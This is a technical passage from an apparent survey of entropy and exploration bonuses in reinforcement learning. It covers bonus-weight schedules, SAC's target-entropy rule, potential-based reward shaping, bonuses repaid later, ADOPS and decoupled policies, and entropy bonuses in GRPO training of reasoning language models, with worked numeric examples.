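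The result depends on computing the entropy separately in each world. If the two worlds are equally likely and the agent averages its visits across them before computing the entropy, TEST also appears to spread visits evenly, and all policies tie. Viteri and colleagues consider only exact maximisers judged on a single run. An agent that trained over many runs in the same world could learn which world it was in by trying TEST during training.

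The example has no task reward, so it shows only what the bonus favours and does not imply an optimality gap. Adding a task reward of 1 per step in the final state that TEST reaches, and none in the other, gives the same trade-off as the earlier problem with two permanent states. At a weight of 0.1, the best policy then almost always chooses TEST because of the task reward, even though the bonus still favours the uninformative action.

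## Weight schedules

A weight schedule starts training with a large bonus weight, which can remove poor optima, and then lowers it so that the final learning objective is close to the return itself and has almost the same best policy. With the state bonus in the valley problem, for example, L has a single maximum at a weight of 0.1, and its policy earns 71.7. At 0.05 the poor maximum reappears, but a learner that has already reached the good one can follow it to a policy that earns 71.8.

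Lowering the entropy weight during training works only if the maximum the learner has found moves continuously to the best maximum of J as the weight falls, and the learner tracks it.

### One schedule that works and one that fails

Suppose an agent makes one decision among three actions that earn 0.8, 0 and 1. Its policy is a softmax with one parameter θ, and each action's score is c(a)θ for a fixed coefficient c(a). The slope of the learning objective is then

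L′(θ) = Cov(c, r) − λθ Var(c),

with the covariance and variance taken over actions drawn from the policy. At a large weight, the second term holds θ near zero, where the policy is almost uniform. The covariance under the uniform policy therefore determines on which side of zero the maximum lies.

In the first problem, the coefficients are −1, 0 and 1. Without a bonus, if θ starts below about −0.33, it keeps decreasing and the return approaches 0.8. Any weight above about 0.23 removes this trap and leaves a single maximum. The covariance at θ = 0 is positive, so this maximum is at a positive θ, towards the best action.

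The second problem has the same rewards, but the coefficient of the worthless action is 0.5 instead of 0. Raising θ from zero now shifts probability from the action that earns 0.8 to both the best action and the worthless one, which lowers the average reward. The covariance at θ = 0 is negative, so at large weights the maximum lies to the left of zero. The table shows the path of each maximum from a weight of 0.6, where each objective has only one maximum.

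| Weight λ | First problem: θ | First problem: return | Second problem: θ | Second problem: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 2.65 | 0.93 | −0.37 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 4.87 | 0.99 | −0.88 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.00 | −4.20 | 0.80 |

In the second problem, a better maximum appears far to the right when the weight falls below about 0.56, and it becomes the global one at about 0.39. The global maximiser then jumps from about −0.2 to 5.1, but a learner that climbs in small steps stays on the left. The schedule hurts a learner that starts at θ = 1, which would have reached the best action with no bonus but is pulled to the left by a starting weight of 0.6.

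The return of nearly random policies thus determines where the path begins, and a good policy surrounded by bad ones is easy to miss. Continuation failed on the tall, narrow bump in the earlier example for the same reason. Tabular policies in finite problems avoid this difficulty because their maximisers follow one continuous path from the uniform policy to an optimal one, which leaves speed as the only concern.

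Lowering the weight too quickly can also make the schedule fail in the first problem. Starting from θ = −3 at a weight of 0.3, gradient ascent needs about 100 units of training time (updates multiplied by step size) to reach −0.5. If the designer cuts the weight to 0.1 after 50 units, the learner is still at about −2.2. At the new weight, gradient ascent from anywhere to the left of −0.5 leads to a poor maximum of L at about −8, so the learner ends up there.

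### Schedules for softmax policy gradient

How quickly the weight can fall depends on how quickly the algorithm settles at each weight. In the earlier two-action example, plain softmax policy gradient took about 10 units of training time to close most of the remaining distance to the maximiser at a weight of 0.5, and about 110,000 at 0.1. This time grows roughly as e^(1/λ), where λ is the weight, so the weight can fall no faster than about 1/log t if the learner is to stay close to the maximiser throughout.

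Mei and colleagues avoid the problem with two stages. The first uses a fixed weight until the best action is the most likely, and the second uses no bonus. They prove the result for a single decision with exact gradients, where the policy that maximises the objective with the bonus ranks the actions correctly at any weight. With K actions, the best one has a probability of at least 1/K when the second stage begins, and plain gradient ascent then brings the loss below 5/(C²t) after t further updates, for some C between 1/K and 1. With ten actions, this guarantees a loss below 0.01 after 50,000 second-stage updates, whatever the starting policy.

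The bound on the first stage is proportional to e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 2.7 at λ = 1, so it favours a large weight. The bound also depends on the reward gap between the best and second-best actions, which the designer does not normally know. Mei and colleagues suggest switching when the policy has almost stopped changing. The maximiser is guaranteed to rank actions correctly only in problems with a single decision. In the two-door example, the maximiser at a weight of 0.1 is more likely to choose the worse door, so the second stage would start out favouring the wrong action.

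They also consider lowering the weight gradually, in proportion to the reward gap divided by log t, which makes the bias shrink as a power of t. They could not complete the proof because their bound on the optimisation error depends on the smallest action probability, which goes to zero if the schedule succeeds.

*Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (Lu, Aghaei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two stages with many and halves the weight at the start of each. Its algorithm does not use the reward gap. Each stage runs just long enough to reduce the gap in L to a constant times the current weight. Since the bias is also at most proportional to the weight, halving the weight halves the bound on the loss. With exact gradients, reaching a loss of ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε^p.

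Convergence at a fixed weight depends on the ratio of the squared slope to the gap in L. The exponent p comes from Lu and colleagues' assumption that this ratio never falls below B₁λ^p during training, for some constants B₁ and p ≥ 1. Over an unlimited run, the assumption fails even with two actions that earn 1 and 0, because near the maximiser the ratio is about 4λe^(−1/λ), which shrinks faster than any power of λ as λ falls. But each stage stops much earlier. When the gap in L is about λ, the ratio is about 2λ, which fits p = 1. The assumption may therefore hold for as long as each stage runs, though this has not been proved. The stage lengths also depend on p and B₁, so the designer must set two unknown constants instead of one. Lu and colleagues chose p = 1 and B₁ = 0.01 by a grid search on separate problems.

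The experiments used single decisions with ten actions. From a uniform starting policy, the multi-stage method did about as well as plain softmax policy gradient, which agrees with the theory, since both need about 1/ε updates when p = 1. In a second test, where the starting policy chose the worst action more than 99.99% of the time, the multi-stage method escaped that policy and reached the best action, overtaking the plain method. A fixed entropy weight of 0.1 also escaped quickly but could not converge to the best action.

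With sampled rewards, the theoretical stage lengths were too conservative to use, so Lu and colleagues made the first stage 5,000 updates long and doubled the length of each later stage, for a total of a million updates. Over 125 runs per method, the schedule again had no clear advantage from a uniform start but gave the best results from a bad one. They state that they do not prove a theoretical advantage for entropy, so the case for the schedule rests on its results from bad starts.

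### Schedules for natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient settles much faster at small weights, in a time of about 1/λ, so its weight can fall as a power of the training time s. With two actions that earn 1 and 0, the difference x between their scores follows

dx/ds = 1 − λ(s)x.

At a weight of 1/(1 + s), the maximiser is at x = 1 + s. A learner that starts from uniform is soon at about half that value, x ≈ (1 + s)/2, which still grows without limit, so the loss goes to zero. At a weight of 1/√(1 + s), the learner stays within about half a unit of the maximiser, but the maximiser moves more slowly. At s = 20, the loss is 0.00003 with the first schedule and 0.017 with the second. Without a bonus it is 0.000000002, since this problem needs no smoothing.

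Sethi and colleagues prove that both schedules work for a class of continuous-time control problems. In these problems, the state moves continuously under random noise until it leaves a bounded region, and actions affect its drift but not the noise. With finitely many actions, the weight 1/(1 + s) keeps the gap in return to at most C/s. With general action sets, the weight 1/√(1 + s) gives convergence, and under a further condition the gap is at most of order 1/√s, up to a power of log s.

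The further condition is that the loss caused by the entropy penalty in each state must shrink about as fast as λ, up to a power of log(1/λ). Sethi and colleagues verify this condition in two cases. In the first, each state has a single best action inside a convex action set, and the objective is smooth in the action. In the second, the action is a single number with a quadratic cost. All the results assume exact gradients, noise that affects the state in every direction, and a policy that can assign any bounded score to each state and action.

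A designer who knows the training time S in advance can get a better guarantee for general actions with a constant weight of log(S + 1)/S, which gives a gap of at most about 1/S, again up to powers of log S. Without constants, the bound at S = 10,000 in the two cases above is 0.0085 with the constant weight and 0.092 with the falling one. But the constant weight leaves a permanent bias, so training for longer than planned eventually stops helping, while the falling weight needs no planned stopping time.

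Lowering the weight faster does not improve the guarantee. With the schedule log(1 + s)/(1 + s), the bound for general actions shrinks only like 1/log s. Old scores decay at the rate λ in the update, so a small weight also slows the removal of the effects of earlier, larger weights. The bound contains an average of those earlier weights, and a fast schedule keeps the oldest ones in the average for longer. This is a limitation of the bound but not necessarily of the algorithm, as the two-action example shows. Sethi and colleagues also computed the bound for weights of the form (1 + s)^(−β). The best β depended on the training time and was still changing at the longest time they could compute.

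Müller and Cayci also choose a constant weight from the budget of k updates, for finite problems with exact soft values. As in the earlier calculation, the total error decays exponentially in √k. The constants differ slightly because they first bound the distance between policies and then convert this into return, which halves the exponent of the optimisation error. The best weight is therefore √(2Δ/(ηk)), and the error shrinks like exp(−√(Δηk/2)), apart from powers of ηk.

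This choice requires Δ, the smallest shortfall of a suboptimal action. Müller and Cayci point out that the designer would have to solve the problem to find Δ. A weight of 1/√(ηk) doesn't require Δ and keeps the exponential dependence on √k, but with a worse exponent. For Δ = 0.01, reducing the exponential factor to 0.01 requires ηk ≈ 4,200 with the ideal weight and about 210,000 with 1/√(ηk).

### Fixed decay and target entropy

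Designers of deep reinforcement learning systems mostly choose a decay by trial and error, which Islam and colleagues found hard even on Frozen Lake.

Soft actor-critic replaces the fixed decay with feedback. The designer sets a target entropy H̄, and the algorithm adjusts the weight after measuring the policy's average entropy H on stored states. As a gradient step on the rule that Yu and colleagues give, the update is

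λ ← λ − κ(H − H̄),

where κ is a step size and λ stays positive. If the policy is more random than the target, the weight falls. If it is less random, the weight rises.

This example again uses two actions that earn 1 and 0, with a target of 0.3 and κ = 1, and assumes that the policy reaches its maximiser after every change of weight.

| Step | Weight λ | Entropy | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
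| 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The weight settles at 0.43 rather than zero, and the agent still chooses the bad action 9% of the time. If all rewards were ten times as large, the tuned weight would settle at 4.3 and the policy would be the same, but the loss would be 0.89. With these larger rewards, a fixed weight of 0.43 would make the loss almost zero. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards to use the rule, but the rule fixes the entropy, so the optimality gap depends on the task.

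The gap would be zero if a third action also earned 1. The policy could then choose evenly between the two good actions, with an entropy of 0.69, which is above the target, so the weight would fall to zero. More generally, the final weight is the return the agent gives up for the last unit of entropy it needs to meet the target.

The entropy target can lower the return in tasks that demand precision. SAC's default target is usually −1 for each action dimension. If actions range from −1 to 1 and only a tenth of that range is safe in every state, a policy that meets this target must choose unsafe actions at least 11% of the time. The target applies to entropy averaged over states, so it lowers the return less when a task needs precision in only a few states.

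### Weights that vary between states

SAC's rule applies one weight in every state, although the entropy reward may distort the values in only some of them. SAC-AdaEnt, the variant that Zhang and colleagues tested on the vehicle and the quadrotor, adjusts for this state by state. It trains both a soft critic and a plain critic. At each policy update, it samples actions from the current policy and compares the two critics' values for them. The policy learns from the plain critic in states where these values differ strongly, and from the soft critic elsewhere.

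The second critic adds computation, but comparing the two critics is harder, because they can agree on the actions the policy samples and disagree about a better one that it almost never tries. Checking ten values in each dimension would take 10,000 evaluations per state for the quadrotor's four rotors and 100 million for the walking robot's eight joints. Zhang and colleagues call a global comparison unrealistic in high dimensions and present the variant as a test of their explanation, not as a new algorithm. They add that adapting the entropy this way may cancel some of the benefits of using entropy.

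A bonus can also fade by itself as the agent learns. A common form is 1/√n for an action that the agent has tried n times in a state, so the bonus falls to 0.1 after 100 tries and 0.01 after 10,000. It fades first where the agent has the most experience and needs no separate schedule. An entropy bonus does not fade in this way because it does not depend on how often the agent has tried an action.

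In large problems, the agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it has to estimate its uncertainty instead of counting visits. A bonus that fades with uncertainty also cannot do everything that an entropy bonus does. In the gridworld of Ahmed and colleagues, the learner had exact gradients, so an uncertainty bonus would have been zero from the start, and the quarter of runs that got stuck on the plateau would still have got stuck.

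### Lowering a state-entropy weight

All the annealing theorems above concern action entropy. For state entropy, the linear bound still ensures that the optimality gap goes to zero as the weight does, but it does not show that a learner can follow the maximum as the weight changes. The mixture algorithm of Hazan and colleagues does not need a schedule, because it relies on a planner that can nearly maximise any fixed reward, and such a planner could nearly maximise the task reward directly.

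The valley is an encouraging case for using the state bonus with gradient ascent. The case for the action bonus is less clear there. Its objective has one maximum at a weight of 0.5 and two at 0.1, and which of the two a learner would reach from the first cannot be determined from the published returns.

Lowering a state-entropy weight has one further advantage: it also reduces the bias that an inaccurate density estimate adds to the gradient.

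### Whether early distortion can be undone

SAC's weight usually becomes small only after the policy has become nearly deterministic. Yu and colleagues object that the bonus may have irreversibly affected training by then. They note that the official implementation starts the weight at 1 and that a much lower starting weight would weaken exploration.

For a tabular policy, the damage is reversible but can take a long time to repair. Suppose natural policy gradient trains an agent on the two-door example at a weight of 1 until the policy settles. The agent then goes through the worse door 78% of the time. If the weight drops to zero, each unit of training time moves the scores back by 0.1, the difference in reward. The policy takes 13 units to return to an even choice and another 46 to reduce the worse door's probability to 1%.

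The delay is much longer if the bonus also applies to steps after the choice. Suppose the worse door leads to four harmless actions at every later step, the better door leads to only one, and γ = 0.99. The future entropy can then push the doors' scores about 139 apart. Undoing this takes roughly 1,400 units, thirty times as long as learning the task from a uniform policy.

In an actor–critic method, the critic's value estimates also have to adjust when the weight falls. In the five-node chain, a weight of 0.2 and a uniform policy add about 0.14 to the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, this adds about 14 to the value of never finishing. Once the bonus is removed, each full round of value updates may remove only 1% of this excess, so reducing it to 0.1 can take about 490 rounds. The incentive to avoid finishing also persists until the bonus per step is below the penalty of 0.05, which for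 a uniform policy requires a weight below 0.07. With a high target entropy, the weight may never fall that far.

Yu and colleagues' experiments show such delays. On the chain, SAC with a tuned weight learned slowly, and its value estimates were far too high before they fell to the correct level. On the two-legged walker, where it had learned to do the splits, it still performed well below SACZero after 5 million steps. Both tasks have episodes that can end, which is where the entropy reward does the most harm, and the experiments did not compare faster and slower schedules. They are good evidence that recovery can take longer than the training budget, but not that it is impossible.

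An early bonus also had a lasting effect in the PPO experiments on chaotic systems, where it was often useful. The policies' robustness to noise still depended on the initial weight, although the last three-quarters of training used the return alone.

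## Bonuses designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged

A weight schedule closes the optimality gap only as the bonus disappears. Other methods aim to eliminate the gap while still using a bonus. Some change the bonus so that it cannot affect which policy is best, and others train a separate policy or value estimate on the task reward alone.

### Potential-based shaping

Most of the first group build on the theorem mentioned earlier, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It concerns bonuses of the form

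F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any bounded function of the state. Adding such a bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however poor the choice of Φ, and no other form of fixed bonus does so on every task.

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. If the process never ends, γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the policy cannot affect. The same sum from any later state s gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q and Q′ are the action values without and with the bonus. The shift is the same for every action in s, so the ranking of actions does not change.

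The cancellation also prevents an agent from collecting the bonus by going round in circles. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in small circles without reaching it. With a potential that rises towards the goal, the agent loses the bonus it earned for moving closer when it moves away again.

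Episodes that end need one more condition, because γ^N Φ(s_N) no longer vanishes. If two final states have the same task reward but potentials of 5 and 0, the agent gets a higher return for reaching the first. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the potential of every final state must therefore be zero. The potential can change during training, provided that each step subtracts the same value that the previous step added.

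### A baseline in disguise

Potential-based shaping does very little for REINFORCE. It replaces Rₜ, the discounted sum of rewards from step t onward, with Rₜ − Φ(sₜ), which is the same as subtracting Φ as a baseline. A baseline doesn't change the average gradient estimate, so in the 15-tile corridor the gradient at θ = 0.3 would be as small as before.

Shaping has more effect when a critic supplies part of the estimate. With Φ equal to the tile number, γ = 0.99 and a critic that starts at zero, a step from tile 5 to tile 6 immediately gets a signal of 0.94, and staying put gets −0.05. The learner would behave the same way without the bonus if its critic started at Φ, so shaping acts as an initial value estimate that experience gradually replaces. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves the corresponding result for algorithms that learn action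 values.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of Φ depends on the initial action values and the task rewards as well as on how Φ ranks the states, and that shifting the whole potential can increase this benefit. At γ = 0.99, lowering Φ by 10 in every non-final state adds 0.1 to the bonus at each step except the last, without changing which states the potential favours.

### Why the entropy bonuses do not qualify

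A potential-based bonus has the same discounted total for every policy that starts from the same state, but the total of an entropy bonus depends on the policy, because the bonus is meant to favour policies with higher entropy.

The bonuses also don't fit the potential-based form at individual steps. If two actions lead from a state to the same next state, a potential must give them the same bonus, but −log π(a|s) is larger for the less likely action. For the state bonus, suppose the agent chooses in the starting state between two rooms it can never leave. If a potential gives a bonus of g at every step in a room, its value there must be −g/(1 − γ). The state bonus in the starting state is the same whichever room comes next, so the potential must be equal in both rooms. The state bonus would then have to be equal in both rooms too, which happens only when the policy visits them equally often.

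Many novelty bonuses can also change the optimal policy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes this risk for two current ones, E3B and NovelD, which are not potential-based. A designer can avoid it by building the bonus as a difference of potentials from the start, as *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) does.

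### Taking the bonus back

An existing bonus can also be converted. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then subtract everything the agent has collected. If Fₜ is the original bonus at step t and the last step is N − 1, the final bonus becomes

−( F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ ).

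The divisions undo the discounting, so the deduction exactly cancels the earlier payments. Here is an episode of three steps with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Original bonus | Converted bonus | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −(1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9) = −1.79 | −1.45 |

The total is zero. From step 1 onward, the remaining total is 0.5 − 0.9 × 1.79 = −1.11, which is the first bonus, 1, negated and divided by the discount factor, 0.9. If the agent had earned 3 at step 1 instead of 0.5, the deduction would have grown by enough to keep the remaining total at −1.11. The agent's current action therefore has no effect on its future bonus total. Prolonging the episode does not help either, because the deduction grows with the delay.

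This argument holds only if no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. For this reason, Forbes and colleagues exclude empowerment, a bonus for states from which the agent's actions strongly influence what follows.

The action-entropy bonus meets the requirement, since −log π(a|s) is known as soon as the agent acts. Whether the state bonus meets it depends on how d is estimated. The exact distribution depends on how the policy behaves later, so a bonus based on it strictly doesn't meet the requirement. A bonus based on a fixed estimate of d from earlier runs does. A bonus based on a nearest-neighbour estimate that includes the current run doesn't, because returning to an old position makes that position look less rare, which reduces the earlier bonus and hence the deduction still to come. A policy gradient that credits each action only with later rewards would then encourage the agent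 to return to old positions.

The converted bonuses sum to zero over the whole episode in every case, so L equals J for every policy. The optimality gap is therefore zero, but the shape of the objective is also unchanged. In the valley, both the good maximum of 71.8 and the poor one of 62.2 would remain, and nothing would keep the policy random. For REINFORCE, a converted bonus that meets the requirement is a baseline that depends on the past.

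### Help from a delayed deduction

Forbes and colleagues rely on the delay before the deduction. Until the agent has learned to expect the deduction, it pursues the converted bonus and may find the task reward on the way. They do not expect the bonus to help an agent that has fully learned its consequences.

The longer 2024 paper generalises the method so that it can cancel each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it. The paper also tests versions that first subtract the running average from the bonus, because a large penalty at the end of the episode could otherwise teach the agent to avoid the states where the goal lies.

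The test environment was DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent trained with PPO has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. The original bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a position within the episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step beside the goal reduces the discounted goal reward by 0.005 and adds a bonus of 0.025/(n + 1). Waiting is therefore worthwhile on any tile the agent has occupied fewer than four times. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training and, in brackets, the number of training steps needed, in millions.

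| Bonus | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | failed |
| Original | 37.3 (1.46) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| Repaid at the end | 37.1 (2.29) | failed |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 36.8 (1.85) | 38.0 (1.19) |
| Repaid after 1 step | 36.2 (5.39) | 35.7 (5.86) |
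| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 36.9 (8.71) | 37.5 (1.67) |

At γ = 0.995, the original bonus made the agent take longer than necessary, and taking each bonus back after ten steps fixed this. All the converted bonuses have the same optimal policies in theory, but the agent failed completely with one of them and still took 51 steps with another. At γ = 0.99, where the original bonus did little harm, the agent was slower when each bonus was taken back after one step than with no bonus. The figures appear to come from one training run per setting, with 16 parallel workers, so small differences mean little.

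On a cliff-walking task that needed no bonus, plain Q-learning found the best route in about 500 episodes. Q-learning with random network distillation (RND), which rewards states where a trained network fails to predict the output of a fixed random one, took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. The converted versions with the average subtracted were about as fast as Q-learning without a bonus.

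### Bonuses whose total depends on the agent's actions

Subtracting the bonuses at the end works poorly in long episodes. In an episode of N steps, the method multiplies the first bonus by 1/γ^(N−1) before subtracting it. At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 600 for a 640-step episode, the longest in DoorKey, but around 10¹⁹ for one of 4,500 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, observed penalties of this size in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The agent soon stood still at every step and never scored.

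Their alternative, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only when it would reverse the task's verdict on an action. It uses separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. V_E and V_I are the two values of the current state, and Q_E is the task value of the chosen action. The algorithm calculates

Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)),

which is how far the action falls short of the policy's average when the bonus counts. If the action is worse than average for the task, ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω).

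Suppose V_E = 1 and V_I = 0.5, so the average total is 1.5. An action has a task value of 0.9, and its present and future bonuses are worth 0.8. Its total of 1.7 is above average, although its task value is below V_E. Ω is −0.2, and the correction brings the total to just under 1.5. If the bonuses were worth only 0.55, the total would be 1.45, which is already below average, and the bonus would stay unchanged.

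ADOPS does not need episodes to end, and its bonus may depend on future actions. The bonus total may also differ between actions, which potential-based bonuses do not allow. Doubling the task reward, for example, preserves every optimal policy, but the added reward is not potential-based. This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which concerns bonuses that must preserve the optimal policy on every task, whereas ADOPS uses its critics to tailor the bonus to one task. L can therefore differ from J and could in principle have fewer local optima, though no theorem shows that it does.

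The proof assumes exact critics and a learner that never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. Neural networks don't reliably meet either condition. With an action-entropy bonus, the guarantee could also take effect very slowly. In a single decision, the policy that maximises L makes all actions equally good once the bonus is included. ADOPS breaks this tie against the worse actions by only ε, which Forbes and colleagues set to 10⁻⁷.

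The tests of ADOPS used Montezuma's Revenge with PPO and RND, with 20 runs for most versions. Bonuses repaid after one step did worse than plain RND (p = 0.009 with the average subtracted and 0.031 without, over 10 runs each). Another test lowered the bonus weight to zero by the middle of training. Scores started well, fell as the weight approached zero and never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS beat this schedule (p < 0.0001 for each). The best version, which phases the correction in as the critics improve, also beat plain RND (p = 0.038), though this is modest evidence because three versions were tried.

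### Separate values for the task and for exploration

In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) keep the bonus separate from the task reward. Their agent learns two values for each action, Q for future task reward and U for future exploration reward. During training, it takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + κU(s, a), where κ sets the amount of exploration. For deployment, the designer sets κ to zero.

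Suppose two actions have Q values of 5 and 4 and U values of 1 and 3. At κ = 1, the agent chooses the second action, because its total is 7 and the first action's is 6. If κ is then set to 0, the agent immediately switches to the first action. An agent that had learned only the totals would have to unlearn the bonus before switching.

Morere and Ramos demonstrate this on a small taxi task, where the agent earns 1 for delivering a passenger and loses 0.1 for each pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. They stopped exploration once five test episodes in a row had returned more than 0.1. Agents with separate values reached this target after 111 episodes on average, compared with 242 for agents with an added bonus, and both had a 90% success rate. After exploration stopped, the average return was 0.08 with separate values, which is still below the target, and −33.26 with the added bonus.

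In seven continuous control tasks that rewarded only reaching a goal, the full method found the goal in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. VIME, which adds a bonus for gaining information about the environment, did so in 40% to 95%. The two methods also use different bonuses, so separation may not explain the difference.

Setting κ to zero does not by itself guarantee the best policy. In the full method, Q predicts task reward assuming the agent keeps choosing actions according to the mixture. Q may therefore be low next to a cliff, where the exploring agent would probably fall but a careful agent would be safe. More training at κ = 0 would correct this.

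The closest equivalent for policy gradients trains two policies. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021), one policy trains on the task reward plus a bonus and collects the data, and a second learns from that data using the task reward alone. In some tasks, the second policy reached higher returns than ordinary bonus-trained agents, with up to about 40% fewer interactions. It was also less sensitive to the bonus weight and to how fast the bonus faded.

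The task policy is hard to train because it learns from actions that the exploring policy chose. The algorithm multiplies each update by the task policy's probability for the action divided by the exploring policy's. If the task policy gives an action probability 0.9 and the exploring policy gives it 0.01, the weight is 90, and a single sample can dominate the update. The ratio also doesn't correct for differences in how often the two policies visit each state. Schäfer and colleagues found unstable training in several tasks and reduced the instability by penalising differences between the policies, which limits how freely the exploring policy can explore. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead keeps the data relevant by drawing several candidate actions from the task policy and favouring those that the exploring policy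 prefers.

These guarantees also depend on details of the training software. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored data, learned critics and reward normalisation among the features that can affect them. For example, stored data cause a problem when the potential changes during training and the algorithm recalculates only one of the two potential terms in the bonus.

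Separate training can supply data that the task policy would never have collected, the kind the learner in the corridor lacked. It does not remove the local optima of J, because the task policy is still trained by gradient ascent on J. To avoid them, the task policy would have to start from parameters that training with the bonus had already moved to a better region, which amounts to a schedule that drops the bonus weight to zero in a single step.

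## Entropy bonuses in training language models to reason

Developers also use policy gradients to train language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the text. A checker compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Without discounting, the return J is therefore the probability of a correct answer, averaged over problems.

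### Group-relative updates

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used variant of PPO, replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the answer shares this advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the learner gets no signal from that problem.

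The usual entropy bonus adds β times the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the sampled answers. This is the update-only version of the bonus.

### The fall in token entropy

Without a bonus, token entropy usually falls fast. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 gradient steps each. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. Accuracy R followed entropy H closely along the curve

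R = b − a exp(H),

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. It also implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out.

The cause is a correlation between probability and advantage. For a tabular softmax policy, one small policy-gradient step changes the entropy in a state by approximately

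−η Cov( log π(a|s), π(a|s)A(s, a) ),

with the covariance taken over the policy's own actions. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to be better than unlikely ones, as they usually are in a model that already writes sensible text. A few tokens account for much of the fall. In one batch, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

GRPO also tends to reduce the variety of correct answers. Suppose three of the four correct answers above use one method and the fourth uses another. All four earn the same reward and so have the same advantage, which means the common method gets three times as much reinforcement. In the simplified model of Jin and colleagues, where each method has its own score, this update raises the log-odds of the common method over the other by 3.5η.

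These findings explain why people add a bonus, but they do not show that low entropy causes accuracy to plateau. Entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training, so they could track each other closely without a causal link. Cui and colleagues say that the relationship may not be universal. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with one run each. One objective drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. Across the objectives, higher entropy did not reliably go with higher accuracy.

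Part of the fall in entropy may also be harmless. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. If wrong answers average 0.6 and correct ones 0.3, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% lowers the average from 0.54 to 0.36, even when neither kind of answer becomes less varied. But the models also lost some useful variety. In every trained model that Yu and colleagues could assess, correct answers covered a narrower range of methods than before training.

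### A vocabulary full of useless tokens

The bonus is harder to use with language models than with a robot or a gridworld because the vocabulary is large. If ten continuations make sense at some position, choosing evenly among them gives an entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.3, while choosing evenly among a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 11.5. The model can therefore gain most of the available entropy only by giving probability to tokens that make no sense.

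The bonus favours useless tokens over sensible alternatives. Suppose the model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.98 and a sensible alternative 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.01 over 100,000 useless tokens. Moving a small amount of probability from the preferred token to the alternative raises the entropy by 4.6 per unit moved, while spreading the same amount over the useless tokens raises it by 16.1 per unit. Entropy does not depend on the reward, so the bonus is the same whether or not a token leads to a correct answer.

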